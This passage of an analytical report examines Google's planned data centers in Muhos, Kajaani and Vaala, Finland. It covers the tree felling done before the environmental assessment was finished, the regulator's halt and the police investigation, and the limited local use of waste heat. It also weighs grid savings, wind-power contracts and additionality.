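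- the number, size and location of the generators, and how Google will store their fuel
- the data center's electricity consumption, for which the program had no figure
- the route and length of the power lines to the Pyhänselkä substation
- how much of the site roofs and asphalt will cover, and a plan for the rainwater that runs off them
- the effects on fish, on ice and on the river at different flows and seasons
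- a map of the sulfur-bearing black shale and acid-forming soils, with measures to keep harmful runoff out of the water
- the reasons for placing the water intake where Google wants it, and other places if possible

Some of these gaps are normal at the program stage. A few are harder to excuse. For example, nobody can judge how a building will look from across the river without knowing its height. The fisheries authority also objected that the program contained nothing about how the data center might affect fish, and that Tuike Finland planned no new fish studies.

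A band of black shale runs across the site and could cause problems as soon as digging starts. The local environmental office wanted the shale treated like acid sulfate soil, which can release acid and metals into streams when exposed to air and water. The office called geological and geochemical studies essential, and the national geological survey advised mapping the shale before excavation or blasting.

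The choice of intake site drew the sharpest local criticism. One resident counted two permanent homes and six holiday properties across the river from the planned pumping station, within 150 to 200 meters of it, and complained that Tuike Finland's noise map placed the nearest sensitive sites on the station's side. Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus agreed that the map was incomplete and told the company to add homes on the north bank. Two residents proposed moving the pipes to where high-voltage lines already cross the river. That looks like a cheap improvement, unless the riverbed there is unsuitable.

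The authority also told Tuike Finland to assess construction at its maximum impact, even though the company hasn't decided how many buildings to put up at once. Building everything in 6 to 10 years would bring neighbors much heavier traffic and more noise than building slowly, but slow construction would leave them beside a building site for up to two decades.

### Can the north use the heat?

The Kajaani site can't pipe its heat to the city as Hamina does, at least for now, because the pipe would have to run about 30 km. The village next to the site can use only a tiny part of the heat. In Muhos, a pipe is feasible because the data center will be about as close to the town as Hamina's is, but the town is too small to use all the heat.

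Pellikka and colleagues assumed that the Muhos data center would draw 500–1,000 MW, nearly all of which would turn into heat. Google has not confirmed any figure. They then looked for customers nearby:

| Possible use | Heat needed per year |
|---|---|
| District heating in Muhos and a new industrial area | 54,000 MWh |
| Drying plastic | 5,828 MWh |
| Drying and preheating crushed stone | 4,335 MWh |
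| One greenhouse of 1,280 m², September to May | 1,203 MWh |
| Keeping two quarry ponds at about 30°C | 526,000 MWh |

Without the ponds, these uses add up to about 65,000 MWh a year. That is 1.5% of the 4.38 million MWh of heat that a data center running at 500 MW all year would give off, or half that share at 1,000 MW. The greenhouse would need 0.55 MW on the coldest days, so 500 MW could heat about 900 like it. The ponds would take much more heat but lose most of it through evaporation. They would mainly dispose of the heat, unless people swam there in winter. The students concluded that using all the heat locally is almost impossible.

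The cooling water figure for Kajaani suggests a similar amount of heat. Evaporating 14 million cubic meters of water removes about 9.5 TWh of heat, equivalent to more than 1,000 MW continuously for a year. This is only a rough check, because Tuike Finland may have included a generous margin in that figure.

The small part of the waste heat that Muhos could use might still be worth having. Pellikka and colleagues calculated that heat pumps could supply the district heating for €5.31 per MWh, compared with €39.60 for wood chips. These figures include only fuel and electricity, not the heat pump plant, and assume that the waste heat would arrive at 60°C. At 30°C, heat pumps of the same quality would use about twice as much electricity, raising the cost to about €11 per MWh. That is still far less than the cost of wood chips, but the town would have to pay for the plant and pipes out of the savings.

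Google has been vague about who would take the waste heat. Readers of the newspaper Kaleva asked where it would go, and Koskela (2026), in *Mihin hukkalämpö menee?*, put their questions to Jukka Vainonen, who runs Google's Nordic data centers, in Vaala on 16 September. Google wrote on its Muhos page that month that "we power local industries by capturing and recycling waste heat", but it had no servers in Muhos and named no customers. Tuike Finland was more specific about Kajaani in 2025. It said it would design the buildings so that others could use the heat, and would warm its own incoming air with it. It had no plans to supply a district heating network but promised to look into it.

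Local organizations want more than that. The Kajaani city government called waste heat the most important climate effect of the data center's operation, according to Kainuun ELY-keskus, and the city already has a project studying how to use heat from server halls. But to use a large share of the heat, Kajaani and Muhos would have to attract companies that need a lot of low-temperature heat all year and are willing to build next to the data centers.

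## The halted site work and the criminal investigation

Tuike Finland began felling trees at Muhos in March 2026, after completing only the first of the two stages of its environmental impact assessment (EIA). Google has argued that it could do this work before the assessment was finished. The Finnish Supervisory Agency (LVV) disagrees, and since October the police have been investigating how Tuike Finland drained the site.

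### What the law allows before an EIA is finished

Two separate rules apply, one of which concerns felling. Peltonen (2026) reported in *Helsingin Sanomat* (*HS*) that an EIA is compulsory for felling on a continuous area of more than 200 hectares if the trees are removed permanently. Ordinary forestry differs because a forest owner who clear-cuts land normally has to get new trees growing on it, while a company that plans to put server buildings there does not intend to replant.

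The other rule concerns the project as a whole. The data centers at Muhos and Kajaani need EIAs because of their backup generators, regardless of how many trees Google fells. The Muhos procedure was already under way on 29 September 2025, the date of the public notice about it, Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus' *YVA-kuulutus* (2025). According to LVV, an EIA is meant to assess a project's likely significant effects before anyone makes decisions on carrying it out or starts essential preparatory work. This rule has no hectare limit, so clearing 50 hectares could break it too.

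The law leaves room for argument about which preparations are essential. LVV drew its own line in the notice it sent Tuike Finland on 6 October, which Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (2026), as the agency is called in Finnish, summarized in a press release:

| Has to wait for the EIA | Can go ahead |
|---|---|
| Felling and removing topsoil | Design |
| Digging, quarrying, crushing and moving earth | Measurements |
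| Ditching | Soil surveys |
| Building site roads and storage areas | Other work with minor effects that is easy to undo |

The test is how much the work changes the land and how hard it would be to reverse, whether or not anyone has started on a building. Felling pines is harder to reverse than digging test pits, because the trees take most of a century to replace and a crew can refill a pit in an afternoon.

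Tommi Muilu, who heads LVV's environmental department, said large-scale preparation can weaken an EIA's influence on a project and leave fewer chances to examine alternatives and prevent harm. Finnish assessments normally include the alternative of not building. The Muhos site has already been clear-cut, so that alternative would no longer preserve the forest, and the consultants will have to rely on earlier surveys to describe what grew there.

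### Clearing the forest

Tuike Finland had not yet made a final investment decision when Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus accepted the company's Muhos program in November 2025. Tree felling began about four months later and continued until August. According to Demokraatti, Google confirmed to the broadcaster Yle that it had felled 330 hectares at Muhos and just under 200 at Kajaani. That is 58% of the Muhos site and nearly half of the Kajaani site.

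A widely quoted estimate is that 250,000 trees were lost at Muhos. Hong (2026), in *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers*, attributed it to The Guardian. That is about 760 trees per hectare, which is plausible for a managed Finnish forest. The area figure is more reliable than the tree count because it comes from Google.

The work included much more than felling trees. In September MTV Uutiset found kilometers of new road at Muhos, although the municipality was still considering the building permit. LVV concluded from the documents it received that builders had also stripped topsoil, prepared storage areas, altered ditches and culverts, and made arrangements for stormwater.

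On 30 April, with felling already under way, Tuike Finland asked LVV in writing whether the clearing needed an EIA. Its consultant, Ramboll, argued that felling 330 hectares did not require one because the company was not harvesting timber for sale. According to Peltonen, someone sold timber from the site. Whether timber was sold seems irrelevant anyway, because the rule depends on whether the forest will grow back. Tuike Finland learned in May that an assessment was necessary.

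These dates, which Helsingin Sanomat took from LVV's public documents, are the most damaging part of the record for Google. Tuike Finland asked its question about a month or more after the felling started, and the felling continued for at least two months after the company got its answer. LVV asked for an explanation in September. The reply arrived on 28 September and was very general, according to the newspaper.

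Tuike Finland pointed out that it had felled less than 200 hectares at Kajaani. That is a good argument under the felling rule, but it doesn't address the rule about projects already undergoing an EIA, which is why LVV's notice covers both sites.

LVV was slow as well. Since the spring it had had Tuike Finland's letter about felling 330 hectares, and in July the local environmental authority sent it a decision that described quarrying for the data center. It did not ask Tuike Finland and the two municipalities for information until 18 September, nine days after Google announced the €13 billion plan, and by then the felling was over. The agency had started operating only in January 2026 and had inherited the Muhos assessment halfway through, which may explain some of the delay.

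### Mud and acid

Trees take up a lot of rainwater and return it to the air, so more rain runs off after a clear-cut, carrying soil with it where machines have removed the surface layer. Late summer was wet in Muhos. On 12 August the municipal manager, Kimmo Hinno, emailed the municipality's technical director that people at Google's site had been in touch about problems with runoff, and that it was presumably the municipality's job to lead the water safely away. Uusitalo reported on the email, which the news agency STT had obtained through an information request. The public heard about muddy water from the site only later in the autumn.

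Settling ponds can catch much of the mud, but acid is a more persistent problem. Black shale and acid sulfate soils do little harm while waterlogged, but a new ditch lowers the water table and lets in air. The sulfides in the shale and soil then turn into sulfuric acid, which dissolves metals. The drained soil can keep reacting for years after the digging stops.

In October LVV said that Tuike Finland's own monitoring results pointed to acidification. It blamed the ditching and other digging and drainage, and considered the measures taken at the site inadequate. Eleven months earlier, the regional authority had required the EIA report to map the acid-forming ground. The company dug and drained the land before finishing the study that was supposed to show where digging would be risky.

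Signs of acidification do not prove lasting damage. Streams that drain bogs and forests are often naturally somewhat acidic, and heavy rain after a dry spell can make them more so even without digging. To measure the harm, investigators will need to know which metals came with the acid and have readings from before March 2026 or from similar streams nearby.

LVV also reviewed Tuike Finland's ditching notification and found it insufficiently certain that the proposed methods would let the company prevent and control the effects on water. On 22 October it demanded a more detailed water management plan, according to *LVV on tehnyt poliisille tutkintapyynnön Googlen Muhoksen datakeskushankkeesta* (Koskela, 2026). The plan was due on 5 November and had to cover heavy rain and melting snow, according to *Finnish police open investigation into Google's Muhos data centre site* (Stanciuc, 2026).

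Snow is a good reason for a deadline before winter. In spring, several months of precipitation will melt within a few weeks and run off 330 hectares without trees. If everyone left the site, the open ditches and bare soil could do more harm than careful repair work. Google therefore reserved the right to carry out "stabilization work" with LVV's permission, according to *Google vastasi viranomaiselle* (Koskela, 2026). LVV asked Tuike Finland which maintenance and protective measures the sites might need. Both sides accept that some work may have to continue during the halt, though they disagree about what happened before it.

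### How LVV stopped the work

LVV's Finnish notice is a *kehotus*, a formal request to comply under section 32 of the EIA Act. This is milder than the order to Google that Stanciuc and others reported. LVV called on Tuike Finland to suspend the work immediately, and by 23 October at the latest, until the assessments for both sites were complete. It gave the company until 14 October to respond and say whether it would comply. If Tuike Finland refused, LVV would consider administrative coercion, a binding order that the agency can back with a conditional fine.

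Google announced the same afternoon that it would comply (Koskela, 2026, in *LVV*). On 14 October Tuike Finland confirmed that it had suspended preparatory work at both sites.

By complying voluntarily, Google avoided a binding order and a possible fine. It also gave up its best chance of a quick ruling on how much preparation the EIA Act allows. Google could have challenged a binding order in an administrative court, which would have had to decide that question. The question remains open for Google and every other developer with a site in an EIA.

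### Google's defense

Google said it had acted in good faith and understood the concern the situation had caused. It also apologized, according to All Things Nordic's *Google's Finnish Data-centre Expansion Has Become an Environmental Test Case* (2026). It argues that it believed it could lawfully fell trees and prepare the land under section 109 of the Building Act and forest-use notices, which owners file with the Finnish Forest Centre before felling.

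Google can also point to a permit issued in the middle of the work. On 15 July 2026 the environmental authority for the Oulu region, which includes Muhos, allowed the contractor GRK Suomi to quarry and crush 60,000 cubic meters of rock for the data center. Oulun seudun ympäristötoimi's *Lupapäätös § 78/2026* (2026) let GRK work from 7 August to the end of the year, every day from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. It required GRK to use quieter methods and machines, control dust, keep absorbent material ready for fuel spills and warn the nearest residents a week before starting.

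The authority took eight days to decide. It estimated that the nearest homes were about two kilometers away and that the noise there would be 30 to 35 decibels, roughly the level of a whisper. Because the quarrying was part of building a data center, the authority held that GRK needed neither an environmental permit nor a rock extraction permit. Anyone affected could appeal to the Vaasa Administrative Court until 24 August, but an appeal would not stop the work.

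| What Google can rely on | What it covers | What it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Forest-use notices | Felling | Clearing forest permanently for a building project |
| Section 109 of the Building Act | Preparatory work, as Google reads it | Whether such work can start during an EIA |
| The July decision | Noise and vibration from quarrying and crushing | Felling, drainage and runoff |

The July decision supports Google's claim of good faith. Officials knew then that heavy work for the data center was about to begin, and they let it go ahead without mentioning the unfinished EIA. A contractor could reasonably have concluded that the authorities had no objection.

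The decision is much weaker evidence that the site work was lawful. The authority was answering a notification about temporary noise and applied no provision of the EIA Act. None of the decision's seven conditions deals with ditches or runoff, and the felling had been going on for four months by then. The quarrying was not subject to other permit requirements because it was data center construction, so Google can hardly present the site as ordinary forestry.

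Google's arguments are also hard to reconcile. In April, Tuike Finland's consultant argued that the felling was exempt because it was not a timber harvest. Google later defended the same felling by citing notices designed for forestry. Each argument may have some legal merit, but neither explains why the felling continued after May. *Mikä on Tuike Finland?* (Huoviala, 2026) reports that Tuike Finland has turned down every interview request, so its side of those months is known mainly from written statements and official documents.

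### The police investigation

The police began with a preliminary inquiry to determine whether there was reason to suspect a crime. Kaleva's *IL* (2026) reported the inquiry on 7 October, citing the tabloid Iltalehti. A week later the police had two requests to investigate and were considering environmental degradation as a possible offense, according to Kemppainen's *Oulun poliisille on tehty kaksi tutkintapyyntöä Googlen Muhos-hankkeesta* (2026). LVV made its own request on 22 October. By the next day the police had three requests, at least one of which alleged a breach of the Water Act, according to Koskela's *Googlen Muhos-hankkeesta yhteensä kolme tutkintapyyntöä poliisille* (2026).

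On 29 October, after receiving five requests, the Oulu police announced a criminal investigation of suspected environmental degradation. According to *Poliisi aloittaa rikostutkinnan Googlen Muhoksen datakeskushankkeesta* (Rahko, 2026), they had opened it that week on the basis of LVV's request and will handle all five requests together. Their preliminary information pointed to "ambiguities and deficiencies in drainage and water management", in a translation that Stanciuc quoted. They may add other suspected offenses during the investigation.

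The investigation means that the police see reason to suspect an offense, which is a low threshold. A prosecutor will decide afterward whether to bring charges, and only a court can find anyone guilty. Environmental degradation under Finnish law requires intent or gross negligence, so investigators will probably examine what Tuike Finland knew about the soil and when it learned of problems with the water. The August email shows that people at the site knew about the runoff by mid-month, but it does not show that they knew about the acid.

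Reports differ on whether the investigation includes Kajaani. Sweden Herald's *Finnish Police Investigate Google Data Center Projects Over Suspected Environmental Pollution* (2026), based on a report by the Swedish news agency TT, named both Muhos and Kajaani. Telecompaper's *Finnish police probe potential environmental degradation at Google data centre project site*, Rahko and Demokraatti mentioned only Muhos. They are almost certainly right, because LVV's request to the police concerned Muhos and the police statement that Sweden Herald quoted refers to a single construction site. TT may have confused the investigation with LVV's notice, which covers both sites.

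The halt and the police investigation are independent. The halt ends when the assessments are complete, while the police expect their investigation to take much of 2027. Google could therefore resume building at Muhos while the police are still investigating what happened there in 2026.

### Reactions in Muhos and nationally

Salmela and Pekki (2026) reported in *Mari Annala epäilee, että Google on rikkonut jopa useita lakeja Muhoksella* that Mari Annala of the North Ostrobothnian branch of the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation suspected Google had broken several laws at Muhos. Lilja (2026) reported in *Google raivasi suojelualuetta jo vuonna 2020* that Annala also recalled Google clearing protected land in Hamina in 2020 and calling it an accident caused by unclear zoning maps. One earlier incident is weak evidence of a pattern, but it should have made Google more careful before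 it began work in another forest.

Annala worries more broadly that developers can bypass environmental studies without being punished. The Muhos case supports her concern so far. LVV can't restore the forest, and its notice delayed Google without imposing a fine. If the police case ends without charges, Google will have had the site cleared several months early, followed by a halt of several months.

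An environmental lawyer instead criticized the municipality, saying in Koskela (2026), published in *Ympäristöjuristi*, that Muhos had given in to pressure from Google and might have acted unlawfully. The lawyer also said that supervision had failed and that the result could be an environmental catastrophe with nobody responsible. LVV has not reported anything as severe as a catastrophe. But the municipality has conflicting roles. It stands to earn €26 million from its land-use agreement with Tuike Finland, its building inspectors supervise the site, and its manager thought in August that the municipality should help get rid of the water.

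Kallio (2026) reports in *Muhoksen päättäjiltä ei heru Googlelle tyylipisteitä, mutta kunta haluaa yhä datakeskuksen* that local politicians were disappointed in Google but wanted construction to resume soon. Two leading politicians, Tapani Ervasti and Jarmo Markkanen, thought Google's haste had not turned residents against the data center. Ervasti chairs the municipal board and has an interest in saying so, but the assessment is believable in a municipality of about 9,000 people that has already zoned land for new apartment buildings and houses.

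Opposition looks stronger nationally. More than 96,000 people have signed a citizens' initiative for tighter control of data centers, Hong reported, nearly twice the 50,000 needed to bring it before parliament. The initiative calls for a fee to compensate communities for environmental damage and resource use, and for protection of other electricity users. Because it concerns data centers in general, the signatures are weak evidence of how many Finns object to the felling at Muhos.

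### What the halt does to the 2027–2028 budget

In October, LVV expected Tuike Finland to finish both EIA reports during 2026. If the reports arrive at the end of the year, the assessments could last until the end of April 2027. The police planned to release more information in December, but that will not change the assessment timetable.

Muhos is the more likely of the two sites to run late. Its report has to fill the many gaps the regional authority found in the program, and now also deal with a drained site and signs of acid in the water. LVV has already completed such a procedure for another company's data center in Pyhäjoki, in the same region. Luonnonvarakeskus' *Lausunto* (2026) shows that LVV was collecting comments on that project's EIA report in early May. LVV has since given its conclusion, Lupa- ja valvontavirasto's *Perusteltu päätelmä YVA selostus Pyhäjoen datakeskus*.

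A halt from early October to the end of April lasts almost seven months. The months before New Year count too, even though they fall outside Google's investment period, because builders have to finish the groundwork before they can put up walls. Google hasn't said how much it intends to spend at each site, so the cost of the delay can only be illustrated. Suppose that 40% of the €13 billion is for buildings and networks, as in Alphabet's overall budget, and that Google planned to spend half of that, €2.6 billion, evenly over 24 months at Muhos and Kajaani:

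| Delay at the two sites | Spending pushed past 2028 | Share of €13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | €0.4 billion | 3% |
| 7 months | €0.8 billion | 6% |
| 12 months | €1.3 billion | 10% |

Google could reduce these sums by building faster later or spending more in Hamina. The halt should have little effect on spending on servers, since Google could not have finished a building at either site by the end of 2028 anyway.

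A court case would threaten the schedule more than a long winter. Opponents can't appeal LVV's conclusion on its own, but they can appeal the permits that follow and argue that the assessment was inadequate. If a court took a year and construction had to wait, the total delay would be longer than any in the table. Finnish authorities can sometimes allow work to start despite an appeal, as the Oulu region's authority did with the quarrying, but after what happened in 2026 they may be less willing to do that at Muhos.

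Vaala could lose more of the investment period than either halted site, although LVV has stopped nothing there. Vaala's assessment was still at the first step in October 2026. The Muhos assessment will have taken about 19 months if it ends in April 2027. At the same pace, Vaala's would end around May 2028, with eight months of the investment period left. Google has postponed the tree felling at Vaala by a year, which may not be enough if it intends to wait for the assessment this time.

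## Building in the north: grid, wind power and storage

Partly because of the grid, Google went north to the forests of Muhos, Kajaani and Vaala instead of building closer to Helsinki, where more of Finland's electricity users are. Frances and Vens, who work on energy strategy at Google, wrote in *Our blueprint for responsible clean energy growth in Finland* (2026) that the company chose the sites with the municipalities, the state agency Business Finland and Fingrid, which runs Finland's high-voltage transmission grid.

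### Why electricity has to travel south

By 2030, about 80% of Finland's electricity generation, mostly wind, will be in the northern and central regions, while roughly 60% of demand will be in the south. These forecasts come from Baringa's *Network impacts of locating demand closer to generation in Finland* (2026), a consultancy study that Google commissioned.

The 80% probably refers to capacity, the plants' maximum output, rather than the energy they produce in a year. All of Finland's nuclear reactors are in the south and southwest, and they produce well over a third of the country's electricity. Wind farms have a large capacity but seldom reach it, so the imbalance is greatest in windy weather.

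In an hour when Finland uses 10,000 MW, the north and center might account for 4,000 MW. If plants there produce 8,000 MW, the surplus 4,000 MW has to travel south. If the wind drops and they produce only 3,000 MW, the same regions need 1,000 MW from elsewhere.

Few large power lines connect northern and southern Finland. Grid planners draw an imaginary boundary across the map, called a cross-section, and calculate how much power the lines crossing it can carry together. Fingrid's *Main grid development plan 2026–2035* (2025) has separate chapters on the Kemi–Oulujoki and Central Finland cross-sections. Power from the Oulu region has to cross central Finland to reach Helsinki. Fingrid can't load every line to its limit, because if one fails, the others have to carry its power immediately.

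Fingrid (2025) wrote that its annual investment in the main grid had grown fivefold by 2025, from about €100 million in early 2020. In *Proposed changes to the structure of main grid fees*, the company wrote that production and consumption are moving farther apart and that reinforcing the grid is not enough. It proposed changing its connection fee to encourage power plants and large users to locate closer to each other.

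Gasgrid Finland (2026), which runs the gas transmission network, describes the same imbalance and attributes the growth in southern demand to data centers and to industry switching to electricity. Gasgrid has a commercial interest because it proposes gas engines as a way to balance the system, but Fingrid, which doesn't sell gas, sees the same trend.

### How a northern site relieves the grid

A new data center needs new electricity production somewhere. The table continues the windy hour above, with 4,000 MW flowing south, and adds a data center that draws 1,000 MW:

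| Where the extra 1,000 MW is produced | Flow south with the data center in the north | Flow south with the data center near Helsinki |
|---|---|---|
| In the north | 4,000 MW | 5,000 MW |
| In the south | 3,000 MW | 4,000 MW |

Wherever the electricity comes from, the flow is 1,000 MW smaller if the data center is in the north. This saves money in three places.

One problem is congestion on the lines between north and south. Finland has a single wholesale electricity price, so buyers and sellers trade as if the lines inside the country had no limits. When their trades would overload these lines, Fingrid has to pay a producer in the north to cut output and one in the south to raise it. Suppose the trades require 5,000 MW but the lines can carry only 4,500 MW. If the 500 MW of replacement power from the south costs €80 per MWh more than the northern wind power, the correction costs €40,000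 for that hour.

Power lines also lose energy as heat, and the losses grow roughly with the square of the flow. Raising the flow by 25%, from 4,000 MW to 5,000 MW, increases the losses by about 56%. Fingrid has to buy electricity to replace the lost energy, and its customers pay for it through grid fees.

The third saving comes from lines that Fingrid can postpone or never build. In a 2024 study of how to connect offshore wind farms, Fingrid found that it would need about 1,000 km of new and reinforced 400-kilovolt lines, but that wind farms off the south coast would reduce the need for reinforcement. Those farms would be closer to users, and moving users closer to production has the same effect.

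In a statement that Google published with its announcement, Fingrid's chief executive, Asta Sihvonen-Punkka, welcomed the choice of Muhos, Kajaani and Vaala. She said there is "significant grid capacity for electricity consumption in the production dominated north", and that sites at strong points in the grid keep down the cost of expanding it and reduce environmental impacts. Fingrid had already made the same argument about wind farms and grid fees, where Google was not involved, so there is less reason to suspect that it was made to suit a customer.

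The argument applies to only three of the four sites, because the fourth, Hamina, is on the south coast. If the halts at Muhos and Kajaani lead Google to spend more in Hamina, the company will add less to northern electricity demand in the first years than its announcement suggests.

The advantage of being close to the electricity supply also depends on the weather. On a calm winter day, the wind farms around Oulu produce almost nothing, and the data centers will need hydropower, imports or nuclear power from the south. Lines that normally carry power south will then carry it north, and they have enough capacity to do so.

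### Baringa's €520 million

Baringa compared adding 1 GW of new demand in the corridor between Oulu and Kajaani with adding it near Helsinki. It assumed baseload demand, a steady draw day and night, starting in 2030. The northern site reduced network costs by about €520 million over 20 years through less congestion, lower losses and fewer new lines. Baringa expects all electricity bill payers in Finland to share the savings.

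Spread evenly over 20 years, the €520 million saving is €26 million a year. A data center drawing a steady 1 GW would use 8.76 TWh a year, so the saving is about €3 per MWh. That is 6% of the recent pre-tax electricity price of €50 per MWh.

These yearly figures treat the €520 million as a plain sum. Economists often discount future savings instead, because money in 2045 is worth less than money today. If the €520 million were a discounted value, the yearly savings behind it would be larger:

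| How to read the €520 million | Saving per year | Saving per MWh used |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | €26 million | €3.0 |
| Discounted at 4% a year | €38 million | €4.4 |
| Discounted at 6% a year | €45 million | €5.2 |

On any of these readings, the saving is useful but modest. The €520 million is about what Fingrid now invests in one year. Finland uses roughly 80 TWh of electricity a year, so €26 million shared among all users comes to about €0.33 per MWh, or 0.03 cents per kWh. A household that uses 5,000 kWh a year would save less than €2.

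Frances and Vens presented the result as savings that "smart siting" could bring to consumers across Finland. That is accurate only if Google would otherwise have built the same data center near Helsinki. Baringa compared a northern site with a southern one, and with either, Finland has to supply another 8.76 TWh a year, more than the Loviisa nuclear plant produces. A wholesale price increase of €0.33 per MWh, paid on 80 TWh, would cancel the yearly saving.

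A large data center near Helsinki would have been a realistic alternative for Google, since Microsoft is building in southern Finland. A full gigawatt at one southern location is less realistic. If Fingrid could not have connected that much demand there, part of the €520 million is a saving compared with an option that was not feasible.

Baringa also calculated that well-located demand could pay about €20 million a year more in network charges than it costs to connect, or about €2.30 per MWh for a steady 1 GW load. Because much of the grid's cost is fixed, this surplus would leave less for other customers to pay. The figure is closer to a comparison with not building at all, but it covers only the grid. It can't simply be added to the €26 million, which measures the difference between two locations.

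The study is very unlikely to have guided the original choice of Kajaani, because Tuike Finland already had an assessment program for that site in June 2025 and Baringa published the results on 9 September 2026, the day Google announced the investment. Google paid for the study and chose the 1 GW figure as an illustration. If the new data centers draw half as much power, the saving will probably be about half as large. It won't scale exactly, because losses rise faster than the power flow and a power line can't be built in part.

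Other companies' projects could change the figure more. New wind farms in the north would make northern demand more valuable, while a few more gigawatts of data centers and factories there could use up the surplus. If Fingrid has already built the new lines south by the early 2030s, northern demand can no longer save the cost of building them. Fingrid's independent reasoning makes the direction of Baringa's result credible, but the amount is much less certain and is best treated as tens of millions of euros a year for each gigawatt.

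### The wind contracts

Google announced additional wind contracts with France's Valorem and Finland's Suomen Hyötytuuli, which it said brought the total capacity it supports in Finland to 629 MW. The two wind farms under these new contracts have a combined capacity of less than 240 MW, and the rest comes from contracts that Google signed years ago. The Next Web incorrectly attributed all 629 MW to the two suppliers.

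Google signed both contracts in 2024 but did not make them public until 2026. Valorem's Matkussaari wind farm in Kurikka has been running since May 2025, according to energy-pedia's *VALOREM Group and Google unveil long-term power purchase agreement* (2026). Suomen Hyötytuuli, which belongs to eight Finnish city energy companies, has operated the Alajoki-Peuralinna wind farm in Perho and Kyyjärvi since April 2025.

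| Wind farms | Capacity | Expected output per year | Capacity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matkussaari, 27 turbines | 148.5 MW | 460 GWh | 35% |
| Alajoki-Peuralinna, 14 turbines | About 90 MW | 250 GWh | 32% |
| Older contracts | About 390 MW | | |
| Total | 629 MW | | |

The capacity factor is a wind farm's actual output divided by what it would produce if it ran at full power all year. Matkussaari's expected output comes from EY (2022), which advised on the farm's financing, and the other farm's figures come from Suomen Hyötytuuli's *Alajoki-Peuralinna wind farm*. The third row assumes Google buys the full output of both farms.

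The older contracts probably cover Hedet, an 81 MW wind farm that sells all its electricity to Google, and a second project by the same developers, Prokon and Neoen. Google also buys all the electricity from Kuuronkallio, a wind farm on the west coast, according to its developer, wpd. Windtech International reports that Google buys a large part of the output of Piiparinmäki, a 211 MW wind farm near Kajaani.

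Google's 629 MW of wind contracts would supply about 1.9 TWh a year at 34% of maximum output, the average expected of the two newer farms. Valorem expected a slightly higher 36% from Matkussaari and its neighbor Kalistanneva, or about 1 TWh a year together. Actual output in Finland has been much lower in 2026. Manner found that the country's wind farms averaged 24% of their installed 9,405 MW, and at that rate Google's contracts would supply only 1.3 TWh a year.

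Manner's average covers only part of one year and includes older, smaller turbines. Owners also stop turbines when the price falls below zero, which a forecast of wind conditions may leave out. Google's wind farms will probably fall between the two figures in a normal year.

That is roughly enough for Hamina. About 142 MW of the capacity that Manner counted in June 2026 was Google's, and it would use 1.25 TWh if it ran all year. These numbers fit Frances and Vens's statement that Google's Finnish contracts have added more energy to the grid than the company has used since its first wind project started in 2019. But the contracts leave only about 0.1 to 0.6 TWh a year for everything Google is going to build. One new data center drawing a steady 500 MW, the low end of what the Oulu students assumed for Muhos, would use 4.4 TWh a year.

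In a letter to the newspaper Kaleva, *Mistä Google tuo oman energiansa?* (2026), Kari Tuomela of Oulu recalled that Ruth Porat, the president of Google and Alphabet, had promoted the investment with the phrase "bring your own power". He objected that Google seemed to be counting wind farms already in operation. He is right about the two contracts in the announcement, which add nothing to the production Finland already had when Google announced the new data centers.

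Google calls the wind power "new-to-the-grid", meaning that the wind farms were new when it contracted them. This does not establish additionality, which requires that the farms were built because of the contracts. If a farm would have been built anyway, buying its power changes who gets credit for the electricity but not how much electricity Finland has.

The evidence suggests that Matkussaari would have been built without Google's contract. EY helped arrange €135 million of financing in 2022, with a loan designed for "fully merchant" projects, which sell at market prices and have no long-term buyer. Valorem planned to start construction that April, about two years before Google signed. Alajoki-Peuralinna was finished in 2024, the same year as its contract, so most of the building work must have been under way or complete when it was signed.

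Valorem and Suomen Hyötytuuli both say the contracts enabled new capacity. That could be true in a weaker sense, since an owner may build in the hope of finding a buyer later, and a fixed income from one farm makes it easier to borrow for the next. Suomen Hyötytuuli says it wants more such agreements. The claim is stronger for the older contracts, because Google agreed to buy from the Hedet wind farm before it was running, when a contract could still help finance it.

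The newer wind farms also give little support to the argument about distance. Kurikka is roughly 300 km from both Kajaani and Helsinki. Piiparinmäki supports the argument much better.

### Matching over a year and matching every hour

A company can compare the wind power it buys with the electricity it uses by year or by hour. Yearly matching compares the totals for twelve months. Hourly matching compares the amounts in each hour, so a surplus in a windy hour does not offset a shortfall in a calm one.

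Suppose a data center draws a steady 150 MW, and its wind farms average 40 MW during the calmer half of the year's hours and 260 MW during the windier half:

| | Calmer half | Windier half | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power produced | 40 MW | 260 MW | 150 MW |
| Data center's demand | 150 MW | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Demand met by its own wind power | 40 MW | 150 MW | 95 MW |
| Demand met by other plants | 110 MW | 0 MW | 55 MW |

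The company can report that wind covers 100% of its electricity use over a year, but only 63% when generation and use are matched hour by hour. It relies on other plants for 110 MW in calm hours and sells 110 MW in windy hours, when others may not need it.

Real wind power varies more than this. In the windiest hour of Manner's data for 2026, Finnish wind farms ran at 81% of capacity. In the calmest, they used slightly more electricity than they produced, because idle turbines need some for heating and control systems. If Google's 629 MW followed the national pattern, its output would range from just below zero to about 510 MW, with an average of 150 MW. The output of a handful of wind farms is likely to vary even more than that of a fleet spread across the country.

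Building more turbines helps only up to a point, because extra turbines produce nothing when there is no wind. Researchers at LUT University in Finland concluded that supplying data centers continuously with wind and solar power is possible and can be economical with backup generation and flexible demand, according to pv magazine's *Renewables-powered data centers feasible with sevenfold solar and wind overbuild, study finds* (2026). This would require building about seven times the capacity needed to simply match demand and discarding a great deal of electricity on windy and sunny days.

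Google's long-term goal, which it calls 24/7 carbon-free energy, is to match its electricity use with carbon-free supply every hour. Its score also counts the clean share of grid electricity, so Hamina could reach 97% even though the wind sometimes stops. Finland's nuclear and hydropower plants make up most of the difference in calm hours.

That way of counting works less well for a large new data center. In a cold, calm hour, nuclear plants are already running at full power and hydropower plants are usually running at high output, so they can't produce more to supply a new customer. The additional electricity has to come from imports or from plants that burn fuel, even if most of the power on the grid then is clean. Google's contract for nuclear power from Loviisa gives it a steady supply on paper in those hours.

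The type of contract determines who bears the cost of the mismatch. Google's agreement for Matkussaari is "pay-as-produced", so Google takes whatever the turbines deliver at an agreed price. On a windy night it may pay €40 for electricity worth €5 on the market, and on a calm morning it gets nothing from the wind farm and has to buy elsewhere. This kind of contract leaves Google exposed to high prices at the same hours as the rest of Finland, although Tuomela wrote that data centers get their electricity at a fixed price.

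### What the battery near Kajaani can do

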